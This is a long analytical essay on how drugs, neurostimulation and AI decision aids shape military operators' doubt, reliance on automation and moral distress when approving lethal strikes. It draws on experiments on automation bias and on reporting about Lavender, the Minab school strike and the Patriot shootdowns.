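Even without drugs, orders can change how people experience causing harm. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim, with the agent giving the victim painful shocks. An action and its effect seem closer together in time when the action is voluntary, so the researchers used the perceived interval to estimate how much control people felt over their actions. By this measure, agents felt less in control when they followed the commander's instructions than when they chose freely.

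In *The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changes implicit behaviors but not explicit evaluations*, Chen, Martínez and colleagues (2022) told 77 people to press a button that started an animated scene of someone harming or helping another person. After a placebo, people took about equally long to start both kinds of scene. After half a milligram of lorazepam, they took 1,127 milliseconds to start a harmful scene and 1,032 to start a helpful one. Lorazepam had made people endorse more harm in dilemmas, but here it seems to have made them hesitate slightly longer before obeying an order to cause harm. Chen and colleagues suggest the drug might even help people cope with coercion, though people felt just as coerced with it as without it. The experiment measured hesitation rather than refusal, and nobody was really hurt.

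A further difficulty is that the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however many lives they might save, so an operator has no lawful equivalent of pushing the man off the footbridge. Deciding to attack a military target when civilians are expected to die as a side effect is closer to flipping the switch, and the law allows it if their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

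Frontal damage, propranolol and citalopram changed people's answers only in personal dilemmas, and lorazepam increased their acceptance of harm only in those dilemmas. The evidence is therefore best for choices that the law has already settled and much poorer for those the law leaves to an operator's judgment. In one experiment that compared harm as a side effect with harm as a means, Arnocky, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave 30 men 150 milligrams of testosterone. The men became somewhat more willing to accept harm as a side effect and less willing to use harm as a means, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. An analyst who had watched a man and his family on video for weeks might also feel that killing him was personal, even from thousands of kilometres away.

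Sacrificial dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. The reader knows who will die and how many people will live. The analyst looking at the truck doesn't know whether the passenger is a child, whether the driver is the wanted man or what will happen if she waits. A drug that changed her answers to dilemmas might change how many civilian deaths she would accept. In the worked example of the 100 scenes, that would change the ratio between the two kinds of harm and so move her threshold for striking. These experiments can't show whether the drug would also change her ability to recognize a child.

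### Marksmanship and empathy

French and Sandstrom (2019) argue that technology might weaken empathy even if its designers wanted only to improve a skill. Their *InterAgency Journal* article, *Military Neuro-Interventions*, is about DARPA's nerve-stimulation programme, Targeted Neuroplasticity Training.

French and Sandstrom start from research suggesting that the brain has an analytic network, used for tasks such as calculation and aiming, and an empathic network, used for understanding other people. Each suppresses the other when active, so people switch between them. Marksmanship relies heavily on the analytic network. If stimulation improved marksmanship by strengthening that network, it might also suppress a soldier's empathy during shooting. And if the new skill faded, the soldier would need repeated stimulation, which might make switching harder in the long run. They compare this to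 forcing a car into one gear and keeping it there until the transmission is damaged.

Such a soldier might hit more targets but choose them less well. French and Sandstrom think target selection and moral injury are bigger problems for commanders than poor aim, and they call for "more discriminating marksmen."

French and Sandstrom would rather use the technology to train people to switch between empathic and analytic thinking. In her one minute, the analyst would need analytic thinking to estimate the passenger's height from the frame of the truck door, and empathy to see why it mattered. French and Sandstrom don't want soldiers to be as empathic as possible, because someone who cannot stop sharing other people's pain may become depressed or unable to decide. They also think that learning a language could exercise the brain networks for both kinds of thinking, so they are less worried about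 using stimulation to help people learn one.

The argument depends on several steps that nobody has tested in soldiers. French and Sandstrom themselves call the idea that repeated stimulation would reduce switching a "hefty assumption". DARPA's programme aimed to make the brain more adaptable in general, which need not favour one network. Some of the research they quote also counts against the argument. After a task pushes healthy people into one mode, they tend to compensate during a break by going further into the other. An hour of analytic training might therefore do no lasting harm, although an operator with no break before the next target would have no chance to recover.

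French and Sandstrom's own proposal has as little direct evidence behind it. DARPA's later STRENGTHEN programme aimed to improve cognitive flexibility, which resembles the switching they propose, but it measured mental health, not the choice of targets. They concede that conventional training may work as well as neurotechnology, or better, and blame the training's weaknesses on a lack of money. The film discussions that Warner and colleagues studied in Iraq were a cheap form of training that may have improved soldiers' treatment of civilians.

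### Dulling memories of combat

Propranolol has also been at the centre of a dispute about memory. Noradrenaline helps fix emotional events in memory, so researchers proposed giving people the drug shortly before or after a traumatic event to prevent PTSD. They aimed to weaken the memory's emotional force without erasing the memory itself.

The timing of the dose matters a great deal, because a soldier who takes the drug before a mission will be under its influence while deciding what to do. Terbeck and colleagues cite earlier warnings that the drug might then change how soldiers assess danger or other people's needs, or remove the bodily arousal that normally guides their actions. Their own experiment is slightly reassuring because the volunteers judged harming people more strictly, but they faced no danger and had no one to help.

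A pill that dulls remorse can't affect what a soldier has already done if he takes it afterwards, but critics fear that it would affect what he does next. Remorse can lead a soldier to report a wrongful killing, make amends or refuse a similar order. They argue that a soldier who could take such a pill after each mission would lose one of the main ways people learn they have done something terrible, and that an army of such soldiers would find killing easier.

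Defenders of treatment reply that suffering and moral knowledge are different things. A veteran who no longer has nightmares about a checkpoint shooting can still remember that he killed a family, believe that it was wrong and regret it. Severe distress may keep him from thinking about the shooting. Many traumatized soldiers have also done nothing wrong, and it would be cruel to leave them in pain to teach them a lesson they don't need.

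The findings on patients with frontal damage partly support both sides. The patients still knew moral rules despite feeling very little guilt, as the defenders would predict, and they rejected every plainly wrong act. But they judged the hard cases differently, which suggests that knowledge without emotion may not always lead to the same judgments. However, their loss of emotion was severe and permanent, and it affected far more than one memory. A treatment that dulled a soldier's emotions about a single event would leave the soldier able to feel guilt about the next one.

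Both sides may also overestimate propranolol's effects. Clinical trials have not reliably shown that it prevents PTSD when taken soon after a trauma, and trials in which patients took it before recalling an old trauma have had mixed results. If it does little to relieve nightmares, there is less reason to give it to soldiers or to expect it to remove their remorse.

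## How do AI recommendations change an operator's doubt?

A decision aid can lower an operator's doubt just by agreeing with her, or raise it by disagreeing. The usual worry is that people will stop questioning the machine. In two experiments, civilians abandoned many correct judgments because a robot disagreed with them. Military participants in other experiments relied on AI much less, and some trusted it less than they trusted people.

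### Wrong prompts and missing alerts

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt. If the AI system has matched the truck to the wrong man and the analyst approves the strike without comparing the faces, she makes this error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If the software puts a box around the driver but none around the passenger, she may never look at the passenger seat.

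Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, review several proposed causes. Handing part of a task to a machine saves effort, so people watch both the task and the machine less closely. They may also credit the machine with abilities that its designers never gave it. Officers who must decide quickly and know their own limits may rely on a system presented as more accurate.

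Reliability can make the problem worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who checks 50 proposals will find about ten mistakes if the aid is wrong one time in five, but only about one if it is wrong one time in fifty. In the second case, most of her checks will seem pointless, so she will probably check less in future and be more likely to miss a mistake.

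The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though they have good reason to follow it. Following an aid is therefore not a bias in itself. In the earlier example of the 100 scenes, the operator had a d′ of 1.5 and struck when her impression of threat exceeded a threshold. Suppose an aid labels 80% of hostile scenes and 80% of civilian scenes correctly, and its mistakes are independent of hers. When it labels a scene hostile, the odds that the scene is hostile become four times as high, and her best response is to lower her threshold by

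(1/d′) × ln 4 = 1.386 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.92.

When the aid labels a scene civilian, she should raise her threshold by the same amount. If the aid labels scenes at random, its label multiplies the odds by 1, and since ln 1 = 0, she shouldn't move her threshold. Automation bias means moving the threshold further than the aid's accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means not moving it far enough.

### A robot that disagreed at random

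In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people with an aid that deserved no trust. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

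A robot then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the final decisions were theirs. It did not actually analyse the images, and it disagreed with each participant's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was right. Participants then answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers never told them whether they had been right, just as operators may not find out after a real strike.

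To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The first experiment had 135 participants, recruited through a university, who met the robot either in person or as a projection. The second was run online with 423 American adults.

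| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence after it agreed | +16 points | +16 points |
| Change in confidence among those who held out against it | −9 points | −8 points |

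Accuracy fell by these amounts only in the half of the 12 trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy over all the trials must have fallen by roughly half as much.

The robot's appearance made little difference, and meeting it in person had no more effect than seeing it on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talkative humanoid robot disagreed, and 65.1% when a box-like machine disagreed in a line of text. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to reverse their identifications, which suggests they trusted its competence and were not just being polite.

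People were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that operators might therefore be less easily swayed by bad advice to kill than by bad advice to hold fire.

The experiments measure how readily people defer to an AI, not how much harm deference usually does. The AI's advice was random, and no armed force would knowingly buy such an aid. Deferring to an accurate one would have raised participants' accuracy. The participants were also civilians, and remembering a check mark is very different from identifying a person on video. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting.

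### Doubting oneself and doubting the machine

In the first experiment, the people who gave in to the AI had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept to their own judgment. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment. People who were less sure at the start thus tended to be the ones who followed the AI's advice, even though it was worthless.

This doubt had some basis, because people whose first answers were wrong were less confident and more likely to reverse them. But they could act on their doubt only by consulting the robot. The photograph no longer showed the symbol, so looking at it for longer could not settle the question.

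Most participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the robot. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Disagreeing in six of twelve trials should have made them doubt at least one of the two. When two parties choose between two options and their mistakes are independent, they can disagree half the time only if at least one of them is guessing. Two parties who were each right 90% of the time would disagree in only 18% of cases. Twelve trials are too few, though, to establish firmly that either the participant or the robot was guessing.

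In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a summary of the experiments, Holbrook calls for "a healthy skepticism about AI", which is more specific than doubt about everything. An analyst who doubts her own eyesight may accept the AI's match more readily, while one who doubts the match may ask for a second source. Both analysts could report the same confidence in the strike.

The robot's agreement may be as dangerous as its disagreement, because it raised people's confidence by 16 points even though it carried no information. This reassurance does no harm when an analyst has correctly identified the truck, but it makes a mistaken analyst less likely to find the error. Neurofeedback training in Japan had a similar effect on confidence, but only after days in a scanner.

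### Experience with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

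Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

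These rates include rounds in which the aid agreed and people had no reason to switch, so they aren't directly comparable with Holbrook's far higher rates. If the aid disagreed in half the rounds and caused nearly all the switching, people switched in about 40% of the rounds in which it disagreed. Switching could also improve an answer, so the curve shows reliance on AI, not errors.

Self-doubt also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, those who knew more about AI used the advice better. Switches that corrected a mistake made up about half of the relevant changes among those who scored lowest on the index of AI knowledge, and nearly 70% among those who scored highest. So deferring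 to AI when in doubt can be sensible if a person also has some idea of when its advice is reliable.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

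The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and lessons on AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for this difference, but not fully for the three years between the surveys, during which AI chatbots became common.

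Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, because the study's totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and people counted as following the advice only if they switched answers. If so, the 45% greatly overstates participants' distrust of the AI.

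Australian officer cadets showed no measurable reliance on AI in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 54 cadets played gunners protecting troops from 500 metres away. They watched clips of someone approaching and producing either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label, others had an incorrect one, and the rest had none. The labels had no significant effect, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27 cadets, with the same result.

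The cadets decided independently but still made mistakes. In the clearer footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when he held an unusually shaped camera, so most cadets would have shot the man with the camera. Correct labels should have prevented this kind of mistake, but they did not noticeably improve decisions overall. Participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

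In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a detailed replica of a targeting aid. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

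Shereshevsky concludes that scholars have too readily assumed that soldiers will approve an AI system's targets without scrutiny. The result is good evidence that Israeli personnel did not prefer the AI system to people. But someone can trust an AI system less than a colleague and still trust it too much. To rule that out, researchers would also need to know how often participants wrongly approved strikes.

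The chance to check the advice may explain part of the difference between these experiments and Holbrook's. The gunners could see the object in the man's hands, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memory. A real operator may face both situations within the same minute. The analyst can replay the video and look at the passenger, but if the match to the wanted man rests on months of phone records, she can do little but accept or reject it.

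### Stress and mood

In Cantelon and colleagues' study, the threat of shocks undermined soldiers' confidence in themselves. If stress does the same to an operator, she might defer to the machine more readily, as Holbrook's less confident participants did. Holbrook and colleagues also argue that stressful, demanding situations may lead people to treat machines more like capable teammates, but their task was not particularly stressful and they did not test the idea. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in rounds where participants had less time and the aircraft were harder to see, but the increase was only about three percentage points.

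Stress can also make people cling to their own view. Kahn and colleagues treat the USS Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. A stressed person may welcome the machine's answer when unsure, but dismiss it after deciding what is happening.

An operator's mood may also affect how she responds to AI proposals. If an operator in a bad mood rejected them as indiscriminately as Pastötter and colleagues' participants rejected moral proposals, she would turn down more good proposals as well as more bad ones. This might look like healthy scepticism to anyone who didn't check which proposals she had rejected.

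A device that calmed the analyst could therefore make her more or less likely to accept the AI's proposal, depending on what made her anxious. If she doubted her own ability, she might come to trust her own judgment more and the AI less. If the proposal itself worried her, she might accept it more easily.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar.

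Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friend from foe. The automated aid made an error, and the established practice of favouring the automatic settings allowed that error to lead to a launch.

The Tornado's crew died because soldiers accepted a computer's wrong classification, so telling every air-defence crew to trust its computer less might have saved them. The same advice would not have saved the passengers on the Iranian airliner, who died because sailors rejected a correct classification. The Patriot crew also had reason to be afraid, because a missile that homes in on radar would have been heading for them. To act on any doubt, they would have had to overcome that fear as well as the system's output and their unit's habits.

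Such cases don't clearly show how much of the failure was psychological. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior people write procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those senior people are at fault. An operator might have strong doubts and still follow the procedure.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

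The public evidence about AI's role in the strike comes from the press. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the AI-assisted targeting system that US forces used throughout the war, recommended the site. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

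The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

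David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but people could still have relied too heavily on AI, since automation bias is a problem only where a person has a decision to make.

The reported causes suggest that doubt failed in different ways. If everyone worked from the same outdated images, rechecking them would not have helped even a conscientious analyst. The staffing cuts affected a civilian-protection office whose staff were responsible for raising doubts on other people's behalf. Newsweek also reports that officials spoke of ignored warnings. If they are right, somebody did have doubts, and others failed to act on them. Without the findings, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much each cause mattered, or whether the person who approved the target felt any doubt.

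### Reducing over-reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining training, better design and better procedures. The experiments give some idea of which measures might work.

A general warning that the AI can be wrong is probably too weak. Holbrook's robot gave one, and people deferred to it anyway. The Australian researchers also gave one, and their participants seem to have ignored even the correct labels. Information about a particular recommendation should be more useful. If the match score of 0.91 is well calibrated, about nine in every hundred trucks with that score carry someone other than the wanted man. An aid could state this and add that the score doesn't cover the passenger. None of these experiments varied the stated uncertainty from case to case, so we don't know how operators would respond to such information.

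In the Israeli study, more detailed explanations removed participants' reluctance to act on the AI system's information. This helps if the information is right, but may remove a useful doubt if it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make users verify the output themselves.

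Another proposal is to make operators reach their own judgment before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced over-reliance. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's answer only on request. But their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so judging first is not enough if the operator can then quietly change her mind.

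A disagreement between an analyst and an AI system would be more useful if it automatically triggered another check. Suppose the analyst is right about 75 of 100 proposals and the AI about 85, and their mistakes are independent. If she always defers to the AI, 15 mistakes get through and her judgment adds nothing. If every disagreement goes to a third reviewer, that person receives about 33 cases, while about four shared mistakes get through unnoticed. Even a reviewer who is right only 75% of the time would reduce the total number of mistakes to about 12. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same outdated image.

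The West Point results give some support for training, but a short course might make operators rely too much on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a modest background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a little training would have this effect on a novice. Still, it is a reason for armed forces to test operators' judgment after a course instead of assuming that it has improved. Those tests should include cases in which the machine raises no alert, because the aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission.

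Most of these remedies take time, and AI systems tend to leave less time for each target because they produce more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The human-led process allows more than three days for each target. A single reviewer who spent half an hour on each of the AI system's targets would need 25 hours to review one day's targets.

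## How do AI systems change the moral distress of those who kill?

An operator can be certain that an AI system has found the right man and still be distressed about killing him. Her distress depends partly on whether she sees the killing as her own act. If the software seems to have made the decision, she may feel less distress, and one Israeli officer has said that a machine's coldness made the work easier. But some soldiers who only watched a screen describe what they saw as the worst experience of their service.

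### The moral buffer

The engineer Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this kind of relief a moral buffer. The buffer, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, stands between a person and the harm she causes. It makes it less clear whose act it was, which lets her distance herself from it. Cummings distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend their own disapproval to do something they would normally condemn. Disengagement happens in a person's mind, and a buffer can make it easier. Because the buffer is part of the equipment or the procedure, a designer can create one by accident.

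One of Cummings's examples comes from hospitals, where doctors use a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation. Cummings feared that, after a long run of accurate predictions, staff would follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer had decided to switch off life support. She offers no evidence that any doctor did so. Much of her article likewise applies research on other subjects to weapons that few people had studied.

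At least four things could produce a buffer, and the oldest is distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Cummings reports that 35% refused when the victim was in another room and out of contact, and 70% when the victim was in sight. In the second case, volunteers also had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate, so touch probably mattered too. She also cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who reports many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand fighting and almost none at long range. But bomber crews were far from their victims long before AI, so distance can't explain what AI adds.

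Displays can make victims seem more abstract. Cummings describes a planning tool for missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and worries that it made planning deaths feel like a game. An analyst who saw only a match score of 0.91 might be affected similarly. Sharp video can have the opposite effect by showing her a small passenger thousands of kilometres away.

Speed may matter because moral distress often requires thought. Fear can arise in a fraction of a second, but the analyst needs longer to notice the passenger, wonder whether they are a child and imagine what the strike would do. According to Cummings, the Patriot crews in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

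The last possible cause is shared responsibility. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they do in a group, and Cummings suggests that a computer can become another member of the group. She cites interviews in which 29 computer science students, all men, held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Giving the analyst better video won't solve the problem if the cause is shared responsibility, and reminding her that she is responsible won't give her time to think about the passenger if the cause is speed.

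### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a buffer in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or finding out why a person had been marked. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", then tracked these people to their family homes, where the air force bombed them, usually at night.

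Common Dreams quotes an officer, identified as B., who spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. B. checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to the voice. This could reveal that a suspect had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required a separate look at how many bystanders it might kill.

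At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. If that rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not everyone on the list was bombed.

One of the soldiers interviewed, quoted in the London Review of Books, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a comrade who had just lost a friend. Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," the soldier said, and that made it easier.

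Arkin claims that a machine without grief chooses targets better than a person who wants revenge. This could be true, but checking it would require comparing Lavender's errors with those of grieving soldiers, and no such figures are public. A separate claim is that Lavender made the work easier to do, which would make it a moral buffer. The two effects can conflict. The people who decided how to use Lavender were angry, and a list of names produced without anger doesn't restrain an angry commander who sets the number of bystanders a strike may kill.

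The Israeli military replied that Lavender is "simply a database" and that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were unnamed and that it had not verified their accounts. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each check even if a written rule required independent checks. Such a rule is harder to reconcile with the claim that the army didn't require a thorough check at all, and outsiders would need the orders and logs to settle that.

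Even if the six officers are right in every detail, their accounts don't show what contributed most to the buffer against moral distress. Lavender's use combined distance, lists of names, haste, approval from above and a machine that could be partly blamed. In Caspar and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who followed a person's orders felt less in control of the shocks they gave, even though no AI was involved. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* is a useful corrective because commanders, not software, decided that a brief check was enough.

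### Officers who could hear the families

In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* added evidence that complicates the idea of a buffer. Its directors, the journalists Abraham and Szor (2026), describe in *‘NAZA’* interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers who worked behind screens. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that the testimony also covers the AI systems that guided attacks.

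One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home. He knew that a man was talking to his wife, that a television was on, that someone was praying or that a baby was crying, and he then cleared the bombing. Asked why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." Abstraction can't have made this possible, because he knew in detail what the people were doing. An operator who accepts a campaign's aim may be able to kill without a machine that hides the victims from him.

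Another account of how AI eases killing focuses on how decisions are divided more than on what any one officer sees. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI broke mass killing into thousands of approvals, each of which could look defensible by itself, and allowed officers to think of themselves as "mere technicians". He recounts that two days into the war, after the air force had struck 1,500 targets, the prime minister asked why it had not struck 5,000. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000. If 100 officers each approved 150 strikes, and each strike killed three bystanders, 45,000 bystanders would die. Nobody would have approved that total, because each decision would concern three deaths and each officer would be involved in 450.

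In *netzpolitik.org*'s interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. If the harm is built into the system, as the title says, an officer could check each name conscientiously and still take part in a wrong that other people had already decided on. His distress would then be about his own decisions on individual names rather than the earlier decision that built in the harm.

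The Israeli military rejects the film's account and calls the film "distorted, misleading and disingenuous" (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *The language of extermination*). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film misrepresents a system meant to minimize casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The witnesses are understandably anonymous because they fear retaliation, but this prevents outsiders from checking what each of them was in a position to know.

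The film is also weak on the narrower question of distress. Abraham and Szor chose not to dwell on the soldiers' feelings because they wanted to keep attention on the victims. They mention guilt, shame and pride among the reasons people agreed to talk, but these are feelings from months or years later, so they are poor evidence of what an officer felt while approving a strike.

### Who feels responsible in an experiment?

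Researchers can separate some of these causes in simulations, though nobody is actually killed in them. In *Capable but Amoral*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) recruited 428 people online to play drone operators. In one version, a terrorist drone carrying a bomb was approaching a football stadium, and players had 30 seconds to choose where to shoot it down. Shooting it down in one place might have an 83% chance of killing 34 people, and in another a 51% chance of killing 87. In a second version, players chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion.

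Each player made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI system. For some players the expert only gave advice, while for others the expert decided and the player could veto. Afterwards the players rated how responsible each party was for the harm, from 1 to 7.

| Party | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.39 |
| Seller of the AI | 3.81 |
| Programmer of the AI | 3.69 |
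| AI system | 2.64 |

Players held the AI much less responsible than the human expert and assigned some of the blame to the people who had made and sold it. But they considered themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the AI or the expert, and whether they made the decision or only failed to veto one made for them. Working with a machine was therefore not enough to create a buffer that made these players feel less responsible.

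This may be because the instructions told players in every condition that they were ultimately responsible. An armed force could tell its operators the same thing. But a player can rate her responsibility highly on a questionnaire without feeling any distress. The players were 26 years old on average, nobody died, and the advice was never clearly bad, so they had less reason than the analyst to blame the machine.

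A later experiment did make people feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a self-flying delivery drone in ten videos. When something went wrong, such as bad weather, six possible actions appeared and people had up to seven seconds to choose. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they did.

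People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and done less to cause it. Having two actions instead of six made no detectable difference. The people with one action chose better in the earlier videos because the AI had removed all the wrong answers. They rejected the remaining action in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

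These participants were largely right to feel less responsible, because they had almost no influence over what happened. A buffer is more worrying when people feel less responsible than they are. The experiment also had no group in which a person limited the participants' options, so the lack of choice may have mattered more than the AI.

The two experiments suggest that people working with a machine still feel responsible as long as they believe they have a real choice. A Lavender officer's task was much like the screen with one available action, since the officer had a single proposal to accept or reject. But an officer who rejected a name might have spared a family, whereas rejecting everything could not save the delivery drone. Although the officer's choice was real, B.'s talk of being a stamp suggests that it did not feel that way.

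Neither experiment closely resembles combat. The defence version of the stadium task comes closer because players chose between groups of people who might die, whereas the delivery drone threatened nobody in particular. Tolmeijer and colleagues also cite research in which people lied more and behaved less socially when they felt less responsible, but lying for a small gain is even less like approving a strike.

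### Distress in front of a screen

Distance and a screen are not enough to protect drone crews from moral distress. In *The person underneath the uniform*, a study of moral distress, the military chaplain Brouwers (2025) asked 25 Dutch veterans about the worst moments of their deployments. One had watched through a drone's camera as a woman covered in blood was dumped in a ditch and died. The veteran could do nothing and called it "the worst thing I have ever experienced".

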